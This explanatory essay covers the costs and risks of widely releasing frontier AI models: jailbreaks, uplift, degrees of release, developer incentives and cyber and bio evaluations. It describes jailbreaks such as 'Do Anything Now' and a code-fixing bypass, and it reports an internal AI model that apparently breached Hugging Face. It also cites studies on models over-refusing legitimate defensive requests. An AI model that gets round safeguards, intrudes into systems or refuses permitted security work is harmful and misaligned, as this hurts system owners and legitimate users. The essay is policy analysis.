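# Wide release of frontier AI models and the risk of misuse when safeguards can be bypassed

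## What wide release, dual use and jailbreaks mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, earn money by letting other people use them. A model is widely released when anyone who signs up can use it. Wide release gives the public a strong tool for programming, research and office work, but it also makes that tool available to people who want to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse some requests and monitoring its users. Safeguards can fail, and they also hinder people who mean no harm.

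A capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of finding security flaws in code in its account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. A programmer who wants to repair the code and an attacker who wants to break into a system that runs it can make the same request in the same words, and the same answer serves both. At the model's launch, Anthropic also described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need such predictions, and someone designing a dangerous virus might need them too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the reported bypass behind the June 2026 recall of Fable 5 consisted essentially of a request like the one in the code example, asking the model to read a codebase and fix its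 flaws.

Asking users why they want an answer offers limited protection because attackers can lie. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, for instance by stating that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests that did not. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation they offer is that people trying to trick a model often claim to be security researchers. Newer models may do better, but no model can tell what a user intends from a request that gives no sign of it.

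*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes deciding which requests to refuse without considering the user's stated intent. Security practitioners and AI safety experts sorted sample requests by technical content and settled on five dimensions: how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defence, and how often legitimate users would ask. In effect, the developer judges the whole group of people who might send a request because it cannot judge the individual sender, so any such rule will refuse some defenders and help some attackers.

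A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In the simplest kind, the user wraps a forbidden request in extra text. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a famous early example called "Do Anything Now", which users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. It was a universal jailbreak, meaning that one technique unlocked a wide range of forbidden tasks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours. Definitions of "universal" vary somewhat, which matters when a company reports that testers found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a technique universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, which could mean only cyberattacks, whereas "Do Anything Now" worked across unrelated subjects.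 Breadth also matters because most serious attacks take several steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step and be stuck at the next.

Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. As CNAS explains, a model learns the line between permitted and forbidden requests from examples. It therefore only approximates that line and will misclassify some requests near it.

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what they could get elsewhere. A model that explains something already on the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing how well each performs a task. But the baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used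 logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw then, before any other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same output gives no uplift today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

### Degrees of release

A developer has options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. The main degrees of release, from narrowest to widest, are internal use, access for vetted partners, a public service with safeguards, and open weights.

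Under internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. Leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders but does not eliminate all risk. Someone may steal the model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The model may also do damage without being stolen or released. In July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its production systems. OpenAI's investigation traced it mainly to an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

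Under vetted-partner access, a developer gives a model only to outside organisations it has checked. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. The aim of such a release is to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, compares a public launch with an early release that leaves attackers one model generation behind. For the step from Anthropic's previous model to Mythos Preview, the early release did better across the whole range of costs examined. Commey argues that a head start helps only if the partners install their protections before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release.

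With a public service, anyone may use the model, but it runs on machines that the developer controls. The developer can read the traffic, block a request, pass it to a weaker model (a fallback), or shut the service down. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on these terms on June 9, 2026. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November successors, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass verification.

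Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its numerical parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer can no longer see what users do, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, because copies remain on other people's machines. But people who can download a model may not be able to run it. Commey notes that when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, which few hobbyists or small hospitals own.

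One finer scale, from Bengio and colleagues, has seven levels of technical access and distinguishes, for example, a chat application from an interface through which customers can retrain the model for their own purposes. A model can also move along the scale quickly, as Kimi K3 did when it went from hosted service to open weights in eleven days. A developer can restrict access again only if it has not released the weights. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users within days of launch and restored it on July 1, but Moonshot cannot do the same with Kimi K3.

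### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum helps to keep the considerations apart. It is an illustration, and not a formula that any company uses:

Net value = B − F − N × q × (1 − m) × H

B is the benefit of the release over a year, and F is the loss from blocking legitimate use. N is the number of serious attempts at misuse in that year, q is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and m is the chance that monitoring then stops it before it does harm. H is the harm each remaining attempt causes beyond what other tools would have allowed, so it accounts for uplift.

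In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 200 serious attempts a year, 5% of them get past the safeguards, monitoring catches 80% of those, and each of the rest adds $50 million of harm. Ten attempts get through, monitoring stops eight, and the other two bring the expected harm to $100 million a year. If B is $400 million and F is $50 million, the release has a net benefit of $250 million.

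| Case | Attempts past the safeguards | Attempts that end in harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, m = 80% | 10 | 2 | $100 million |
| q doubles to 10% | 20 | 4 | $200 million |
| m falls to 60% | 10 | 4 | $200 million |
| q = 10% and m = 60% | 20 | 8 | $400 million |
| No safeguards, no monitoring | 200 | 200 | $10 billion |

Doubling q doubles the harm. Letting monitoring fall from 80% to 60% does too, because it doubles the share of attacks that monitoring misses. With the other figures fixed, the release stops being worthwhile once q passes 17.5%. The bottom row is an extreme version of open weights, in which every attacker removes the safeguards and there is no monitoring. Real cases would be milder, since many would-be attackers lack the skill to remove safeguards, and B would probably rise while F fell. Still, the row shows how much the case for a hosted model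 depends on q and m.

F should be taken more seriously than it usually is. Commey reports that when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they first turned to commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands in the evidence. These safeguards were meant to stop attackers, but they slowed the staff during a live response. The staff finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

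Researchers have developed more detailed versions of this calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from each success, and compares the result with a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. Its inputs are ranges drawn from expert judgement. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer estimates the risk without deploying the model and the risk of deploying it with safeguards, then takes the difference. Both methods are only as reliable as their estimates, and there is little public evidence for most of these quantities.

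### Who bears the harm

The sum above includes costs and benefits for everybody, but a developer deciding on a release has no particular reason to count them all. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Harm from misuse is a clear example, because the victim of a cyberattack is usually neither the company that sold access to the model nor the customer who bought it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when frontier models make cyberattacks easier, the harm falls mainly on victims and institutions, and developers do not fully account for it when deciding on a release.

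If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it counts a $100 million loss to society as $10 million. Commey writes the developer's aim as profit minus a fraction χ (chi) of the total harm, where χ is 0.1 in this example. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has an equivalent expression for companies that deploy AI in their own systems. If a breach costs the company L and outsiders e × L, the total damage is (1 + e) × L, so a company that bears a tenth of the damage has an e of 9. The larger e is, the more likely the company is to deploy a system that society would be better off without.

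The developer does not collect all of the benefit either. A volunteer who uses a model to repair a flaw in free software protects everyone who runs that software, but pays the developer no more than the price of a subscription. Suppose the developer captures a share c of the benefit, net of the cost of blocked legitimate use, and bears a share χ of the harm. Society gains from the release if B − F exceeds $100 million, while the developer gains if B − F exceeds χ/c times $100 million. With χ at 10% and c at 40%, the developer's threshold is $25 million, and it will go ahead with some releases that do more harm than good. With c at 5%, the threshold is $200 million, and it will shelve some releases that would have been worthwhile. If the two shares are equal, the developer's threshold matches society's. So the familiar claim that developers release too much does not follow from the externality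 of harm alone. It also depends on the assumption that they capture a larger share of the benefit than they bear of the harm, which is plausible for a company with paying customers and little legal liability.

The simple thresholds also leave out the fact that withholding can be profitable. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access protects its subscription revenue by not publishing its weights, whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. A company that wants to make its model an industry standard or undercut a competitor has the opposite incentive and may publish too readily.

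The argument is less balanced on safeguards. Halving q in the example would save society $50 million a year and the developer $5 million. A safeguard that did this at a cost to the developer of $20 million would be well worth it for society but a loss for the developer, no matter how much of B the developer captures. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) likewise concluded that AI companies will tend to underinvest in preventing harm to third parties. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a launch for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

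Developers still spend on safeguards. Anthropic reports that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before it launched Fable 5. Reputation, the threat of lawsuits and the prospect of government intervention all give companies reason to take a larger share of the harm seriously. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these pressures are strong enough, because a company's account of its own diligence is weak evidence.

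### Limits of the calculation

The terms in the formula affect one another, although the formula treats them as independent. A developer that lowers q by blocking more requests also raises F, because some of those requests come from legitimate users. N depends on q because, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recognises, some people will not bother to try if getting past the safeguards takes weeks of work. N also depends on the technology as a whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, with and without AI. In most of its scenarios the total is higher with AI, partly because AI draws in people who would not otherwise have attacked anyone.

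B and H also depend on each other. Defenders who use a model to repair their systems reduce the damage that attackers can do with the same model, so part of the benefit appears as a smaller H. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the outcome depends on the gap between the defender's model and the attacker's, not on their absolute capability, and a single figure for H cannot represent that gap.

When H is measured against what other tools allow, each developer can correctly say that its new model adds only a little to what attackers could already get. But Bengio and colleagues warn that such small additions can compound over successive releases into a large increase in total risk, even if each one looked acceptable. For example, if ten releases each add $10 million to the yearly harm, the total rises by $100 million.

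Averages also describe rare catastrophes badly. Two incidents a year at $50 million each give an expected annual harm of $100 million, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. Yet a society can absorb the incidents as a running cost, learn from them and adjust its defences, while the years without a disaster give no warning of one. Commey's model addresses part of this problem by letting harm grow faster than the attackers' advantage and by adding a separate penalty for irreversible losses, but its user must still decide beforehand how heavily to weigh a catastrophe.

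Catastrophic harms also make the externality worse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that a harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. A company that can pay at most $10 billion bears at most a tenth of a $100 billion loss, even if a court holds it liable for the full amount.

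## Why developers want their strongest models widely used

### Revenue and computing commitments

A developer gets its share of a model's benefit mainly through sales, which grew very fast in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's securities filing of November 2, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to spending $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice and taking $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.

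OpenAI is still private, so its figures reach the public through leaks. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, based on documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. On that measure, OpenAI spent a little over $2 for every $1 of revenue.

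Google depends much less on selling models. Its cloud division, which rents out computers and sells access to AI, took in $30.7 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The division's operating profit was $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google also reaches the most consumers, with a billion Gemini app users by its chief executive's count.

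| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | Securities filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | adjusted loss of $10.9 billion | Press reports of investor documents |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | profit of $11.1 billion | Alphabet's earnings report |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Adjusted results also leave out certain costs. Anthropic's 15% profit margin, for example, excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges.

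This revenue has to cover very large spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute (the processing power that models need) and infrastructure, over a period Rijo describes as the next two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists even larger commitments of $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), but it earned an operating profit of $40.6 billion in a single quarter. Google also profits when the models of Anthropic, its competitor, sell well, because $121.3 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Google's cloud.

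Anthropic's customers have promised it far less money than it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of that money even if demand for its models is low, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services not yet delivered.

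Withholding a model reduces a developer's income but leaves most of its costs in place. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Giving up a dollar of sales therefore saves about 15 cents at most, and nothing if the company must pay for the computers anyway. If third-quarter revenue had been a tenth lower with the same costs, the operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times the actual loss.

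Anthropic could still use any spare computers to build its next model, since it spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the same half-year, four times what it spent on serving customers. Customers who cannot have the newest model may also keep paying for the previous one. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion at the end of September, enough to pay operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years with no revenue. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A delay of several weeks would not endanger the company, but several years of slow growth might. Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

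Misuse also threatens revenue. Anthropic warned investors that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, that misuse in biology could do even greater harm, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Large fixed costs make such an incident more dangerous to the company, but only if people can trace the harm to its model.

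Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to demand a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance investors' returns against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The board may forgo revenue for the sake of safety, and it decides how much.

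### Competition

The cost of delaying a model depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. Suppose a company with revenue of $1.3 billion a week, roughly Anthropic's third-quarter average, delays a model by six weeks, and the model would have brought in an extra $100 million a week. If the nearest rival is five months behind, the company's old model remains the best on the market and the delay costs $600 million. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the rival has the better product for four of the six weeks. If 1% of the company's revenue moves to the rival in each of those four weeks and takes half a year to win back, the company loses about another $1.4 billion. That brings the cost of the delay to about $2 billion, more than three times as much. All of these numbers except the weekly revenue are invented, and the result depends on how readily customers switch.

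The year's results suggest that newer models and lower prices attract spending. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, a recovery that The Straits Times attributes to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same period from 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, blames the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined increase in revenue fell from about 87% in the second quarter to 62% in the third, though its revenue still rose by more dollars than OpenAI's.

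Competition also reduces the revenue from a wide release. Anthropic says contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

A company whose rivals are close behind can argue that waiting would do little for safety, because attackers could soon get a similar model elsewhere. This is reasonable if the company takes its rivals' plans as given. But its rivals can make the same argument, and then nobody waits, even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

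He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, a developer gets some of a strong model's competitive value from using it internally, even if the public never gets access.

### Learning from use

Developers learn things from public use that their own tests miss. Some of this is ordinary product feedback, as when users rate answers, ask for new ones, throw away the code or give up on a task. Real requests can also be valuable for training because they show what people want from a model. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's service, paid people to write and rank answers to them, and trained models on the results. Evaluators preferred the answers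 of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A public service also attracts people who try to bypass its safeguards. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched records of ordinary chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that users had invented without being asked, and found about 5,700 distinct clusters of tactics. A developer can train its classifiers (the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests) on such attempts. It can also study harmless requests that its classifiers blocked, and look for groups of accounts that share a technique.

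Wide use matters most for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations will produce about a hundred examples, although the developer still has to notice them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of learning a central argument for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) and called for rapid feedback and careful iteration. The argument is strong when each failure does little damage, but much weaker for biological weapons, where the first failure could be catastrophic. Developers also see what people ask for but seldom what they do with the answers, so they learn more about attempted misuse than about actual harm.

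Developers can learn from traffic only if they keep some of it, and customers may object. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention on Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. A company that deletes its customers' data quickly will find it harder to recognise a slow attack spread over many conversations.

### Recruiting and keeping staff

Researchers may want to work where many people will use what they build, and some Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly for this reason. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that sharing it makes a company culturally attractive. His remarks are direct evidence of the motive, but they come from an employer describing its own appeal and concern open weights more than paid access. A researcher who wants recognition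 might be just as happy with a published paper.

A popular product can also drive researchers away. A commentary quoted on Molly White's page *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* argues that ChatGPT's success turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer technology company almost by accident, and that large numbers of staff left because of the resulting conflict, many of them for Anthropic. If so, researchers chose an employer more for its mission than for its number of users. The commentary gives no count of departures, and people change jobs for many reasons.

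Wide release may also help a company recruit in a less direct way, even among people who have no interest in its chatbot. Sales support the company's valuation, which determines what its employees' shares are worth. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026, and that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

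However, some staff left in 2026 because they thought their employers were careless. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The same month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

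Two resignations are weak evidence of how many people are leaving. Coxon's and Robinson's reported complaints are also not about wide release itself, since a company could release its models widely and still test them carefully, or keep a model secret and run it recklessly. But the departures show that a company can lose staff by seeming to put speed before safety, and these may be the staff it needs most to release models safely. Bengio's appeal raises a similar problem, because a company whose cautious employees have all left may become less cautious. Whether that outweighs the pressure their departure creates depends on how much influence they had inside the company, which outsiders can hardly judge.

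Revenue and open publication probably help developers recruit researchers, but there is little evidence that researchers insist on the public having the strongest model. Some argue for keeping such models internal. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do so with future frontier models.

### The public interest in wide access

Wide access has benefits beyond the developer's profits. Most people who defend computer systems do not work for large security companies. A hospital's only system administrator can use a strong model to find and repair flaws that nobody else will look for. A scientist at a small university can get help with an analysis that would otherwise require a specialist, and a firm of five people can attempt work that used to require a whole department.

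A developer cannot know in advance who will put a model to the best use. A programme that admits selected partners will tend to favour established organisations with a clear plan, and will miss a person with an odd but valuable idea. Nobody records the discoveries that excluded users would have made, so these losses are hard to see and advocates of wide access can easily exaggerate them.

Access also affects who holds power. Anthropic warned investors that AI deployed at scale could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. If only a few companies and governments can use the strongest models, they may gain advantages in business, science and security that others cannot match. This is especially likely if a company uses its best model to build a better one, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plans to do. A developer can still benefit from a model it withholds from the public.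 Selling subscriptions lets more people use the model but leaves the developer in control, and only publishing the weights would spread both use and control.

The last argument is that society adapts better in small steps. Altman argued in 2023 that a gradual introduction gives people and institutions time to understand what AI can do, adjust the economy and write rules. Schools, courts and hospitals learn more from using a tool every day than from reading a report about it. If companies kept their models secret for years and then released a much stronger one, everyone would have to adapt at once. But the time between releases may be too short for this to work. If a city needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems and a stronger model appears every few months, the city will know about the danger but won't have time to remove it.

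Developers have a commercial interest in these arguments. The commentary on White's page calls the fit between Anthropic's safety mission and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". This interest does not make the arguments false, but it is a reason to trust them more when they come from people who do not sell models, and to check whether a company still follows them when doing so would cost it money.

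### What a restricted release could also achieve

A company can grow quickly while holding back its best model, as Anthropic did. Its revenue rose 144% in the quarter from April to June, when the public had a Mythos-class model for only a few days. Around the start of June, it overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. But this is only one case, and a favourable one, because Anthropic had other strong models on sale and investors may have expected it to release Mythos more widely later. Anthropic could have done much worse if a close rival had been selling an equivalent model to everyone.

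Large customers would be the easiest to keep. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and by September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. A company could vet that many organisations, but their share of its revenue is less clear. Anthropic also says that about 250 customers are above $10 million and more than 1,900 are above $1 million. Together, the three counts imply a minimum of only about $5 billion a year, and the true figure is probably much higher.

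But vetting existing customers does not bring in new ones. Anthropic said in early 2026 that businesses that start with a single use of Claude later expand it across their organisations. By then its programming tool Claude Code, which it opened to the general public in May 2025, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Some of the programmers who tried it presumably persuaded their employers to buy it. A developer could still gain many customers this way if it offered the public a weaker model and reserved the strongest for vetted organisations.

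Vetted users can give good product feedback, and hired testers can try some of the attacks a model would face after wide release, but neither group behaves like the general public. Partners chosen for their trustworthiness will seldom try to misuse a model, so a trial among them without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will work against other users.

A restricted release meets part of the need for defence, and may do so earlier than a wide one. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find and close security flaws while the model was unavailable to the public. Repairs to widely used software protect people who will never have access to the model, but they do not help a system administrator whose hospital has a flaw in its own code. A simple application process could bring in more defenders, scientists and small firms, but each extra applicant adds to the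 work of checking and the chance of admitting an attacker.

Restricting a model to selected partners does least to address the concern about concentrated power. Even if the developer chooses its partners carefully, it still decides who gets access, and those it turns down may be its partners' competitors. A fixed date for wider release would limit how long the partners' advantage lasts and would give society some time to prepare, provided that the partners share what they learn.

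## What a bypassed model adds to an attacker's means

Holding back a strong model costs its developer money and deprives hospitals, scientists and small firms of a useful tool. Whether holding it back is justified depends largely on how much more attackers can do with a bypassed model than without one.

### How researchers measure uplift

A test that compares people using a model with people using only the internet measures what AI as a whole adds. To measure what a new release adds, researchers must also test people using an older, weaker model on the same task. Suppose 60% of participants finish the task with the new model, 50% with the older one and 20% with only the internet. AI as a whole then adds 40 percentage points, but the new release adds only 10. Readers therefore need to know which comparison a claim about uplift is based on to interpret it.

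Few published tests cover every condition. Most cyber tests let models work alone and compare them with older models. These tests are fairly cheap to run because a computer can check the results. In biology, the laboratory work is often the hard part, so a good test needs people, equipment and weeks of time.

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's June account of its tests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, concludes that Fable 5 therefore gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. Someone who gets past the classifiers has something close to Mythos 5, which is the same model without them. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore roughly measures what an attacker gains from a complete bypass. The attacker would gain less from a narrow jailbreak, and more from a bypass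 on any request that Opus 4.8 also refuses.

### Cyberattacks

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, make the program misbehave in a controllable way, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run the attacker's commands. Anthropic tested these stages separately, with all safeguards off.

In CyberGym, the model received a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and had to reproduce it. It had one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, it had to find flaws without hints in current versions of 228 open-source projects and exploit each one as far as it could. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and could earn up to 16 flags for reaching stages between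 a simple crash and full control.

| Test | Result measured | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets crashed, or worse | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model could corrupt memory by writing to it, or worse | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench | Flags earned over three attempts | 40% | 69% | 78% |
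| Firefox 147 | Attempts that gave a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The last row comes from a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In each attempt, the model started from one of 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147, and its exploit had to read a secret and copy it to another folder. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, five for each group. Opus 4.8 often took control of one of the processor's registers but rarely turned this into a full exploit.

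Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw described to it, but far worse at turning a flaw into a working exploit. A bypass would therefore help most with the later stages of an attack. This matters because patches are public, so an attacker can study a patch to learn what it repairs and then attack people who have not installed it. ExploitBench gives the model the same starting material.

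The Firefox figure overstates what an attacker could do to an ordinary user. Anthropic ran the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that normally isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would usually need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Mozilla had also fixed these flaws in Firefox 148, so the exploits would work only on older versions.

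A gap in success rates also matters less when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt by Opus 4.8 had an independent 8.8% chance of success, about 24 attempts would give the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt by Mythos 5. Attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But an attacker who needs only one working exploit, for any flaw, could have got one from either model, so a bypass would mainly save that attacker time and money.

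On harder tasks, retrying may not help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. An early version of Mythos 5 later did so in 6 of 10 attempts. However, neither model could finish a similar range with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

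By December the newest models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so on this task the newer models could do something that repeated attempts with Sol had not achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

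AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a better guide to a fully bypassed model than to the public service. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intrusion and stop it within those five hours. But many small organisations have nobody watching their networks either, and at $50 each, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of them.

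### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model meets this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

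In June 2026 Anthropic said it could not be fully confident whether Mythos 5 met CB-1, and applied the corresponding protections as if it did. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear decision than for earlier models. It also expected Mythos 5 without safeguards to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. So a model can fall short of CB-2 and still give dangerous people substantial help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company released the next version in September in the same two forms, with biology safeguards on the public one.

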